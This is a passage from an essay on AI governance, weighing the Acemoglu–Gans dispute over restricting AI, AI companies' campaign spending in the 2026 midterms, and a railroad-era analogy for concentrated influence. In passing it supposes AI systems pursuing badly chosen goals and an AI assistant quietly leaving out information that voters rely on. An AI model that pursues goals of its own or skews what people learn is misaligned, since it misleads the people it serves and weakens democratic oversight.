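Acemoglu and Gans disagree more about restrictions. Acemoglu thinks AI systems may be brittle and prone to pursue badly chosen goals. By Gans's account, Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe uses. Gans objects that this would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few. He argues that if governments had taken this approach from the start, most people would not know about AI today and many start-ups would not exist. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with people's faults, though he admits to a bias because one of his own ventures might not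 survive strict rules.

Acemoglu and Gans both worry that a few people will control AI. Acemoglu fears they will choose what it is used for, and Gans fears that only they will be allowed to experiment with it. These concerns need not conflict. A law that bans everyone from using AI for a certain purpose gives nobody exclusive control, unlike a licence that only large companies can afford. Gans's preference for fixing problems after they appear makes sense for a bad tutoring program, but not for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

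AI executives also say that they want democratic control. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) replies that this position is incompatible with racing to build machines that replace people, because nobody voted for that or would if given the chance. Nobody voted for steam engines or the internet either, and legislatures regulated them later. Lovely's point is stronger if AI could become impossible to reverse before legislatures act. How people would vote is unknown and probably depends on what they expected to receive.

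### Campaign money and the railroad precedent

American elections offer some evidence of how much political influence AI companies now have. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments. It supported candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supported stronger AI safeguards.

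Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. A month before the vote, Dayen (2026) reported in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that even the industry's biggest tycoons were holding back money because it might hurt the candidates they supported.

The election results show that money does not simply buy elections when voters dislike its source. But they are weak evidence about AI spending in particular, because Democrats won both houses by wide margins and AI did not seem to decide many races. The winning side also had an AI company's money. Campaign advertising is only the most visible form of influence. Italian firms gained from employing local politicians without having to win votes, and six technology companies agreed on safety standards directly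 with President Trump.

The media scholar Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, expects this kind of influence to grow. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centres between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 percent of GDP a year. Railroad construction took 2.24 percent of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. The railroad era made a few industrialists very rich, and some of them bribed politicians to protect their monopolies. A railroad company could make a town's land valuable or worthless by choosing where to put a station. Zuckerman thinks AI companies could have a similar but less visible power, because they will influence what information people find.

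The amount of spending is the least convincing part of this comparison. A country can spend heavily on something without giving anyone much political power, as the United States did with its interstate highways. Dependence on a few suppliers is a better reason for concern. A farmer with one railroad nearby had to pay what it charged, and a voter who gets most news through one AI assistant may not notice what it leaves out. But a voter who doubts the assistant can ask another much more easily than the farmer could relocate.

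Railroads also show that economic power can provoke a political response. Farmers' movements won state laws on railroad rates in the 1870s. Congress created a federal regulator in 1887, but it did not get clear power to set maximum rates until 1906. The farmers had votes, and the railroads needed their freight. If AI companies came to earn most of their money from other large companies, the public would have votes but much less economic leverage.
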